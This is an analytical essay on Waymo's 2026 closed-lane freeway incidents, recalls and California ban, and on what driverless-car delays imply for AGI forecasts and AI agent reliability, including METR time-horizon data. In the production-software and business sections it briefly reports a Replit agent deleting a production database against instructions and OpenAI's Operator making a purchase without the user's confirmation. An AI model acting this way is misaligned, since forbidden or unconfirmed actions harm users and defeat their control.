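Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says that one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how well its cars recognised closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a lane and into active roadworks. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

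Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Steering away from a hazard is usually right, as is making way for a bus, so some of these entries may also have come from a conflict between sensible behaviours. Such conflicts could cause many edge cases. Fifty driving rules make 1,225 pairs, and many of them might clash only in unusual circumstances. But a better general method for deciding which rule takes priority could resolve many conflicts at once.

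Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and started to lift the restriction on 25 June, after it had begun updating the cars' software. The new software was better at recognising roadworks, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might already be in them. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had driven into one.

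Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

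In the spring there were 13 entries in 38 days, and in the autumn there were 11 in 40 days with a fleet about 16 percent larger. The June update therefore seems to have made little difference. The comparison is rough because the cars may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn, and the April restrictions probably held down the spring count.

The three entries on 9 November are probably the ones that California's DMV said happened on US 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* dates the Burlingame entries to that week, but Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates them to 5 November. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued to operate on other streets and to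 test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. Each covered 4,488 cars, according to Rivers, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that report probably repeated the figure from the June filing. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a final remedy for closed lanes.

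### Police directing traffic

The DMV's order also cited an incident on Interstate 280, where a Waymo tried to pass police during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass while crews clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake, and an officer swerved in front of it.

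Hogan was confused by a traffic break the first time too, but stayed behind the police car. Hogan argues that driving is partly a social activity in which people improvise rules with waves and glances, and expects engineers to solve these situations as the cars encounter them, "recall by recall". That may be too pessimistic about traffic breaks, because a rule against overtaking a patrol car that is zigzagging with its lights on would cover nearly all of them, including those the fleet has never encountered. Some of Hogan's other examples are harder, such as a person who isn't a police officer waving the car through a red light, or an officer directing it onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive.

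The hand-signal recall followed a collision at a junction. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car apparently moved off when it should have stayed still. As in the Uber and Cruise crashes, the software seems to have made too little use of what its sensors had just detected, which suggests that some failures in very different situations have a similar cause.

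Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November, before it filed the recall. A few weeks of driving is too little to show whether the update works, because police rarely direct traffic by hand and a blocked view at the wrong moment is even rarer.

### Many cars failing at once

Of the 13 freeway entries in the spring, 12 happened on two days. If the entries had been independent and averaged one every three days, the chance of at least one day with seven entries in that period would have been about three in a million. The failures were clearly correlated, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake. This makes the fleet's record harder to interpret, because seven entries at similar closures on one day are weaker evidence about other closures than seven spread over a year.

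Remote assistants can also be overwhelmed when many cars need help with the same problem at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymos stopped at junctions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). California drivers are supposed to treat a junction with dead lights as an all-way stop, but a car that requests confirmation from a remote assistant before going has to wait for an answer.

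A hypothetical example shows why the wait can be long. Suppose 1,000 cars in one city share 70 remote assistants, the number Waymo had on duty for its whole fleet in February 2026. On an ordinary day, each car requests help about once every 20 minutes, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The assistants receive about 50 requests a minute, which keeps about 25 of them busy. Because the requests come at unrelated times, the number of busy assistants typically varies by about five (the square root of 25), so 70 are more than enough.

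Now suppose the traffic lights fail across the city. Each car asks for help after every two minutes of driving, and each answer takes a minute because the assistant has to watch the crossing traffic. Avoiding a queue would take 333 assistants. The 70 on duty can answer only 70 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 14 minutes. It spends two of those minutes driving, one getting help and 11 waiting. At any moment, about 790 cars are waiting, many of them blocking other traffic. With twice as many assistants, each car would still wait four minutes each time it needed help.

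A bigger fleet makes ordinary requests easier to staff. Four times as many cars would keep about 100 assistants busy, with a typical variation of only ten. But a bigger fleet doesn't help in a power cut, when requests grow in proportion to the number of cars. A company could pay hundreds of assistants to be on call for a few bad hours a year, but it would probably do better to improve the software so that cars cross junctions with failed lights without requesting help. It could also take cars off the road as soon as the first ones report an outage.

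Waymo used restrictions of this kind for floods. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company describes how, on 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but its software chose the wrong response and drove on at a lower speed.

The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. The final remedy was still under development, according to NHTSA's letter about the recall in May. A storm can flood many streets at once, but forecasters usually see it coming, so Waymo can keep cars away before any of them needs help. It gets much less warning of power cuts. Keeping cars away from possible floods also means that people lose the service in bad weather, including on roads that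 stay dry.

### Fewer crashes and an imminent hazard

The DMV based its case against Waymo on repeated incidents. A spokesperson told KQED that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" for similar ones in May, and that the cars kept entering places where people and equipment were at work. To regain freeway access, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other road conditions. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

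Waymo told ABC News that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). It has called the incidents largely isolated and describes the recalls as standard steps in improving its technology. It also says that, overall, its cars have had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

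Both positions can be right, because an average over all driving hardly changes when one rare kind of failure becomes dangerous. The autumn's 11 freeway entries came at about two a week. If one in ten had injured a worker, a worker would have been hurt about every five weeks. But at four million miles a week, Waymo's injury crash rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen from 82 percent to 81.

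The average also doesn't show who faces the danger. Road workers turn their backs on a closed lane, and children step out in front of a school bus, because they trust that no traffic will come. A fleet could make streets safer for most people and still put these groups at greater risk.

Waymo's crash record is weak evidence about freeways because the comparison with human drivers excludes freeway driving. The eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision don't establish much either. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, they rule out only a collision risk above about 24 percent per entry. Even that assumes the entries were independent, which the three on 9 November probably weren't.

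The best argument against the ban is that some passengers will now make the same freeway trips with human drivers. If Waymo's cars are also safer than people on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. The published comparisons can't settle this. The DMV limited the possible harm by banning only freeway driving. It also had good reason to ask for evidence before allowing another attempt, because a fix had already failed.

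Regulators have to make similar judgements about school buses. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The comparison is fair, but a software fault affects thousands of cars until somebody fixes it, so NHTSA has reason to act even if the cars break the rule less often per mile than people do.

### How rare these situations are

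TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues that roadworks are not rare, since they occur daily on American freeways. School buses are just as ordinary, and Waymo's engineers didn't need a fleet of thousands of cars to discover either. Floods, power cuts and traffic breaks are less common, but any experienced Californian driver could have named them.

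The failures were rare per mile. Waymo's cars received 12 school-bus citations over 51 days while driving about 24 million miles, or one citation per two million miles. At that rate, a person who drove 12,000 miles a year would get one about every 170 years, while the fleet got one about every four days. The fleet's cars also entered closed lanes in the autumn roughly once per two million miles of total driving, although the rate per freeway mile must have been higher.

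These recalls therefore only partly support the long-tail explanation. Most of the situations were of familiar kinds that the cars usually handled. The software failed in a small share of encounters, because of a changed prediction, an unusual arrangement of cones or a blocked view. Several filings also describe faults in the software's general logic, which engineers could have looked for in advance by testing what happens when two of its priorities conflict.

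The number of incidents will also grow with the fleet unless the software improves. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars and each drives as far as it did in February 2026, they will cover about 26 million miles a week. At one failure per two million miles, a failure like the school-bus one would happen about 13 times a week. The public and regulators mostly react to the number of incidents, not the rate per mile, so Waymo would need to make such failures nearly seven times rarer to keep the weekly number at its 2026 level.

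## The argument over whether general-purpose AI faces the same delay, 2019 to 2026

Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do any intellectual work a person can, have treated driverless cars as a warning since at least 2019. Both fields had impressive demonstrations, large investments and executives who predicted early arrival dates. Forecasters disagree about whether the cars were late for reasons that apply to AI in general or for reasons specific to driving.

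### Driving as a lower bound

Brooks made the simplest argument in May 2019. He assumed that an AI with human-level abilities could drive a car at least as well as a person, and he accepted Urmson's estimate that cars able to drive anywhere were 30 to 50 years away. He concluded that AGI would take at least that long. He corrected readers who thought he was claiming that driving requires AGI.

Brooks was writing against people who expected AGI soon. In a survey at a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37 percent of respondents expected it within five to ten years. He also called the 18 experts in a book by Martin Ford "wildly optimistic" on average, but his argument doesn't support that. Urmson's range ends in 2069, and the experts' average date was 2099. They look optimistic only if driving is far easier than the rest of human intelligence, which Brooks believed but did not argue for separately.

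Urmson's figure, which probably described how long driverless cars would take to spread, is also a poor measure of when engineers will know how to build something. Brooks now separates these speeds in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026). He allows ten to twenty years for a new research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, typically twenty or more for software to spread, and more than fifty years of wide use before a technology reshapes an economy. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. His examples show that people have often been wrong about this, but not that the speeds never change.

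### Outliers in open-ended domains

In August 2023, days after California let Cruise and Waymo expand in San Francisco, a driverless car got stuck in wet concrete. That month, Marcus extended his argument about cars to machine learning in general. Where nobody can list everything that might happen, he argued, some situations will never resemble a system's training data, so automated doctors, virtual assistants and home robots would fail on unusual cases as the cars had, probably for years. He saw the same weakness in large language models, which learn by predicting text, because they too depended heavily on what their training data included.

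Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* somewhat supports the distinction between open and closed domains. It shows that AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, have become moderately more reliable in highly structured settings but barely more reliable on open-ended tasks.

Marcus also called it insane to expand driverless service without a proper solution to edge cases. His warning looks right about Cruise but wrong about Waymo, whose cars still fail in unusual situations but have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A system that fails on outliers can be useful if the outliers are rare enough and most of the failures are mild. Forecasters can use Marcus's argument to predict what kinds of failures will happen, but they also need to know how often they will happen and how much harm they will do.

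### Lost bets and hidden difficulty

Early in 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets, because almost everyone he talked to disagreed with him. That April he put the chance at 60 percent, and by 2018 he put it below 50. After losing, he thought that 30 to 40 percent would have been a reasonable forecast in 2016, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60.

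The loss made Christiano a little more cautious about AI. He still gave a roughly 30 percent chance that by July 2033 AI would matter as much to the economy as cheap simulations of any human expert. He thought driving depended unusually heavily on vigilance, because most minutes of driving are easy and a few rare moments matter most, while software engineers can take their time, write tests and check their work. But he concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "good enough" was bigger than outsiders tend to guess, in AI as well as in cars.

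Christiano's losses justified a small change of mind. Suppose he had thought his 60 percent forecast was equally likely to be right or to be too optimistic, with 30 percent the correct figure. His chance of losing was 40 percent if 60 was right and 70 percent if 30 was. Losing therefore raises the probability that he was too optimistic from 50 to 64 percent. A dozen independent losses would have raised it to more than 99 percent, but his bets were all on nearly the same event, so together they count for little more than one loss.

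Christiano also reported that the people he met in the car industry had thought his forecast too high, whereas the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30 percent by 2033 was too low. Selection may explain part of the difference, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. But the car engineers had also chosen their field and were still sceptical.

In July 2023 he made a new forecast, with a median of about two and a half years for driverless cars to reach ten of the 50 largest American cities. Waymo expanded from five cities in 2025 to 14 in September 2026, so he was probably less than a year too early, depending on which of those cities count.

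Steve Newman, a software engineer, argued in 2023 that some problems reveal their full difficulty only as people solve them. A driverless car has to stay in its lane before it can meet windblown rubbish, and cope with rubbish before it gets far enough to disrupt a fire crew. As far as Newman knew, nobody had predicted that people would stop driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Because each success uncovers more work, extrapolating from current abilities gives forecasts that are too optimistic. Newman expected the same with AGI and had a timeline of decades in mind.

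His argument predicts the direction of the error but not its size. If the error is steady, forecasters can correct for it. Musk's promised date slipped by about nine months a year, so each year brought it only three months closer, and forecasters should have read "one more year" as four. Engineers can also find later problems early by using simulation or sending cars to difficult places, and an AI with millions of users receives a huge variety of requests within weeks. Newman accepted that tasks can also be easier than expected. Computers learned to play chess without general intelligence, so other tasks may also need less of it than people assume.

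### Capability and reliability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself games such as chess. In both cases, each improvement allowed practice under more realistic conditions, which produced better data for the next version. AlphaZero took hours, but the cars took over two decades because safety limited how much each round of practice could expand on the last.

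That limit increases the number of rounds needed. Going from a thousand practice runs to a billion takes six rounds if each is ten times as big as the one before, but twenty if each is only twice as big. A round also takes much longer when it requires a season of careful road tests instead of a few minutes of computing.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever mistakes are costly and simulation is poor. For example, an agent can't learn to book travel by buying thousands of wrong tickets. Much of what employees know is unwritten, and companies are reluctant to share data, so agents may have to learn separately in each industry or even each firm. They conclude that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the methods improve quickly. One study they cite found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent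 of working hours.

They also describe how a test can hide a failure. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. These were ordinary cases, so the example supports distrust of test scores more than it supports the long-tail explanation.

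Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish reliability from capability more exactly. They run each task several times, and if an agent succeeds in a share p of them, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time at every task scores 0. Both are 50 percent accurate, but users can learn which tasks to give the consistent agent.

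Their other measures test whether an agent copes with faults and reworded instructions, whether its stated confidence predicts success, and how much harm its failures do. They leave harm out of the overall score because an average could hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

In *New Paper*, a post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent needs 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before it can operate alone where the stakes are high. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach this. They reject a straight-line projection of their data, which would make agents perfectly reliable in three years, partly because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, though they say this expectation could prove wrong.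 They also accept that an agent doesn't need to be as reliable if a person reviews its output.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave a similar account in October 2025 in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In about 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo arranged a ride for him around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close. He now says he is extremely unimpressed by demos.

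Karpathy calls what followed a "march of nines". Something that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. Tesla gained two or three in his five years there, and he said there were more to go. He thinks the gap between a demo and a product is especially large when failures have serious consequences. He says this applies to production software, the code that real customers depend on, because one mistake could leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He expected agents to take about a decade to become as useful as an employee or an intern.

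When Patel asked why it would be ten years, rather than one or fifty, Karpathy said the figure was an intuition from about 15 years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out. He didn't derive it from the nines, and he didn't say how many nines agents had or how many they needed.

A rough calculation for cars can start by assuming that the car he rode in would have crashed about once every ten miles without help. Human-driven vehicles go about 301,000 miles between police-reported crashes, or 30,000 times as far, so matching them would take 4.5 nines of improvement. At Tesla's pace of 20 to 30 months per nine, that would take between 7.5 and 11 years and end between 2021 and 2025. Waymo opened to the public in 2020 and had a good crash record by the end of 2024, so constant work per nine fits the history fairly well. The starting rate is a guess, however, and assuming one crash every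 100 miles would make the end date about two years earlier.

The 1/t law also predicts that each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work if hazards are evenly spread, although each then needs ten times the exposure of the one before. A popular AI system gains exposure much faster than a test fleet, so developers should spend less time waiting for rare failures to appear, even if each nine takes as much work as it did at Tesla.

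Patel gave the usual reply that driving is held to an exceptionally strict standard. He said that people make a driving mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without a mistake. (At 12,000 miles a year, driving 400,000 miles would take 33 years.) Karpathy answered that a catastrophic coding mistake every seven years would be very easy to make. Patel then pointed out that an agent writes code constantly, so it would do seven years' worth of work in much less time.

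A large group of AI agents would do years of human work very quickly. A thousand agents working day and night at human speed would do about 4,200 forty-hour weeks of work every week. If each made one serious mistake per seven years of human work, together they would make 11 or 12 a week. At one mistake per 33 years, they would still make more than two a week.

### Patel's objections

Patel suggested that much of the delay in driving came from problems that AI developers have since solved. Engineers had to give cars reliable perception and enough common sense to respond to someone waving them down the road. Language models and models trained on images now start with much of this, so moving AI into a new kind of work might be like taking a current driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed that the newer systems generalise better but said they were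 still fallible and had many gaps. He doubted that anyone was getting "magical generalization" out of the box.

Waymo's expansion gives Patel's comparison some support, since preparation took about four years in Phoenix and ten months in Tampa. But driving is the same task in both cities, while accountancy and nursing have less in common, so the comparison works only if general models can carry over most of what they need from one job to another.

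Patel also argued that software is easier to copy, since adding a robotaxi means building another car, while running another session of a model adds little cost. Karpathy conceded most of this and said that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. But he replied that law, insurance and public reaction would still slow deployment, and asked what the equivalent of a traffic cone on a Waymo would be. Low copying costs could let software spread faster than robotaxis once it works, but they don't make the software more reliable.

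Patel also objected that a car has to react within a fraction of a second, so its software must be small. He guessed tens of millions of parameters. A model that writes a report can be far bigger and take minutes. Karpathy roughly agreed, though he expected some limits on response time in office work too, because companies would have to supply so much computing. Extra time is most valuable when a system can use it to check its answer.

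Karpathy also denied that self-driving was finished. He said that Waymo had few cars because they weren't economical. He also suspected that remote staff were more involved than people realised, though he admitted that he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. Waymo's later staffing figures limit how involved those staff could be, since they allow less than two minutes of attention per ride.

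Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that Waymo already works very well and that its economics will follow. He considered driving an example of a technology that spreads slowly, and compared it to Covid-19 in January 2020, when most people hadn't yet noticed its exponential growth. Waymo's weekly rides grew from 100,000 in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every six months. But by February 2026 they had reached only a little over 400,000, so the doubling time had lengthened to more than a year.

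Mowshowitz's better point was that Karpathy expected AI to keep improving at roughly its past rate, even though AI was already speeding up AI research. A car that drives better can collect more data, but it can't help develop its next software the way a better coding model can help build its successor. That help could make the later nines come faster for AI even if each takes as much work as the last. Mowshowitz also observed that a decade, Karpathy's supposedly pessimistic forecast for AGI, would be a very short time for such a large change.

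### Five conditions

Much of this disagreement depends on which tasks people have in mind. Five factors help determine whether a task will have a delay like driving's: how serious one error would be, whether someone can check a result before using it, whether the system can try again, whether a person can handle the hard cases, and whether one improvement fixes many rare failures.

The cost of an error determines how many nines of reliability a system needs. If a correct result is worth $1 and a mistake costs $10, the system breaks even at a success rate of 91 percent. If a mistake costs $1 million, the system breaks even at about 99.9999 percent, or six nines.

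Checking and retrying can make an unreliable system's results reliable without improving the system itself. If an AI has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a perfect checker rejects the failures, 66 attempts give a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success. If the chance is one in 1,000, about 3,000 attempts give a 95 percent chance. A driverless car can't rely on this method to avoid collisions, because it can't undo a collision and try again.

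If a checker wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad answers, and nine in ten answers are bad, about 8 percent of the answers it accepts are wrong, however many attempts the AI makes. Retries also help little if every attempt fails for the same reason.

A person can take over the hard cases only if the system recognises them in time. If an agent would fail one task in 100 but hands nine in ten of those tasks to a person beforehand, one task in 1,000 ends in an undetected failure. That is a tenfold reduction without making the agent more capable, which is why Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent's confidence predicts its success.

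Systems that rely on human help also need enough people available to give it. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but their requests for confirmation came faster than the remote staff could handle. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis become profitable, and reports that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. An AI agent that often needs small amounts of human help could be uneconomical for the same reason.

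The hardest condition to check in advance is whether one improvement will fix many failures. A general model has an advantage because better reasoning might help with law, code and medicine at once. But every copy shares the same faults, and retraining can introduce new ones.

| | Driving | Proving theorems | Production software | Running a business unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one error | Up to several deaths | Wasted computing | From a wrong label to a huge data leak | From a refund to bankruptcy |
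| Checking before use | Rarely enough time | Complete for formal proofs | Partial | Weak for most decisions |
| Retries | None in an emergency | Almost unlimited | Many before release | Few |
| A person takes the hard cases | If the car can wait | Yes | Yes, if reviewers have time | No |
| One improvement fixes many failures | Sometimes | Probably often | Often, but it can add new faults | Unknown |

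### Theorems, software and businesses

Proving theorems differs from driving on nearly every condition. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read carefully, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

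An AI working on such a proof can make any number of mistakes, as long as the checker rejects them. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but that is a far smaller job than checking the proof. Marcus's argument about unfamiliar situations is also less of an obstacle here, because the checker can reject a faulty proof even when nothing like it was in the training data.

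Christiano's point about tests applies to the many faults in production software that tests can reveal, and Karpathy's comparison with driving applies to those that tests miss. Engineers can test code, review it and release it to a few users first. If a fault breaks one session in 1,000, a trial of 10,000 sessions will produce about ten failures. A security hole may cause no failures until an attacker finds it, so the same trial could miss it.

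Agents that act directly on live systems are more like driverless cars, because their mistakes can do damage before anyone checks their work. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A backup can repair that kind of damage, and a company can deny the agent permission to delete anything, much as Waymo keeps its cars out of places they can't handle. Backups and restrictions are generally easier to add to software than to a road, so agents that work on production software should on the whole be delayed less than driverless cars were.

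Running a business without supervision combines several of the difficult conditions. The situations are open-ended, the results of a decision may take months to appear, and no person handles the hard cases. An AI that made 200 important decisions a day would make 73 mistakes a year at 99.9 percent accuracy and about one every 16 months at 99.999 percent. Many of the mistakes would be minor, and human managers make plenty too, so the business could survive at 99.9 percent if none of the 73 was ruinous.

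Rabanser and colleagues also cite two errors that differ in how much harm they could do. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something without the user's confirmation, which a refund might fix. A New York City government chatbot gave business owners illegal advice, which could have exposed anyone who followed it to penalties. AI does have one large advantage in business over driving, because most business decisions can wait an hour. The AI could use that time to look for its own mistakes or ask another system to check for them. It would still have trouble with decisions such as whether to trust a new supplier, because no tool can check them the way Lean checks mathematical proofs.

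### Brooks's premise in November 2026

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, nine days before Alpöge released the proof. Brooks's argument still holds, because an AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis but can't drive lacks something that most adults can do, and so isn't AGI in his sense. But his argument limits only how soon AI can acquire the last human ability, not the order in which it acquires the others. It is therefore consistent with AI solving one of the hardest problems in mathematics before cars could reliably recognise a closed lane.

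People who cite driverless cars to predict slow progress throughout AI usually assume that driving is one of the easier things people do. Christiano warned against this assumption in 2023. Evolution made people excellent at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving may feel easy to us and still be as hard for a machine as engineering or science. Alpöge and Claude also faced a very different standard from Waymo. They needed one correct proof, however many attempts failed, whereas Waymo lost access to freeways because of a handful of failures in millions of miles.

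The order matters because Brooks went on to dismiss predictions of danger from AGI, arguing that if AGI is a long way off, nobody can say anything sensible today about the threats it might pose. That argument assumes that the important risks and benefits require an AI with every human ability. A system that excels at mathematics or programming could have large effects before it can do a taxi driver's job.

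The date for driverless cars also depends on progress in AI more broadly. Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years was for an industry in which people write the software and diagnose its failures. If AI takes over much of that engineering, cars that can drive anywhere could arrive sooner, which would also make Brooks's lower bound for AGI earlier.

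## Measured reliability of general-purpose AI, 2025 and 2026

Whether AI faces a delay like that of driverless cars depends partly on how reliable AI agents already are. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that agents can complete much longer tasks than before, but they provide far less evidence about whether agents can succeed at least 99 percent of the time, as unsupervised work often requires.

### How METR measures time horizons

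METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. This means o3 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about 110 minutes, however long o3 itself took.

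For much of 2026 METR used a set of 228 tasks that take people between one second and more than 20 hours. Most are software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and results that a program can score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. When METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run. The professionals are new to each problem, so somebody who already knew the project would often be faster.

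Each AI attempts each task several times, typically six or eight. METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). The 50 percent horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the formula to 80 percent and solving for t gives an 80 percent horizon of h/4^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon if β is 1, but a tenth of it if β is 0.6.

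### The newest horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's latest results, which come from a new task set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50 percent success rate. The time horizon of the best models has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found that it doubled about every seven months since 2019.

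This time a careful forecaster was too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, which made the forecast look much too low. If a working week is 40 hours, the November result is near the top of the range Cotra had thought likely.

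Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon was a little over one hour, about a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. If GPT-6 Astra's curve has the same slope, its 80 percent horizon is about four hours.

The exact lengths are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task set. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that 80 percent of such estimates for the older tasks were within a factor of four of the true time. METR also found that excluding publicly available tasks would cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because of a few machine-learning problems.

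The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with several treatments of the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### The half-life model

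METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three used for test drives, an AI would have to complete about 300 tasks without a failure to show 99 percent reliability, and about 3,000 to show 99.9 percent.

Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate these horizons from the 50 percent one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumes that a long task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that the risk of failure per minute of human working time is constant. If an AI has a 50 percent chance of getting through a stretch of length h, it has a 25 percent chance of getting through two and a 12.5 percent chance of getting through three. Its chance of completing a task of length L is therefore 2^(−L/h), and h is its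 half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay.

If an AI completes a task of length L with probability 2^(−L/h), where h is its 50 percent horizon, then the longest task it can complete with probability p has length h·log₂(1/p). This is 0.32h for 80 percent, h/69 for 99 percent, and h/693 for 99.9 percent.

When an AI first reaches a 50 percent success rate on a task, its h equals the task's length. For it to reach 99 percent on that task, h has to grow 69-fold, so the delay is log₂(69), or about 6.1, doublings.

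| Success rate | Longest task, as a share of h | Doublings after reaching 50 percent | Delay if h doubles every 3.6 months | Delay if h doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 34 months | 66 months |

Suppose an AI in November 2026 completed 50 percent of 40-hour tasks. At the current pace, AI would complete 99 percent of such tasks by September 2028 and 99.9 percent by September 2029. The November 2026 model would complete 99 percent of 35-minute tasks, but it would reach 99.9 percent only on tasks of about three and a half minutes.

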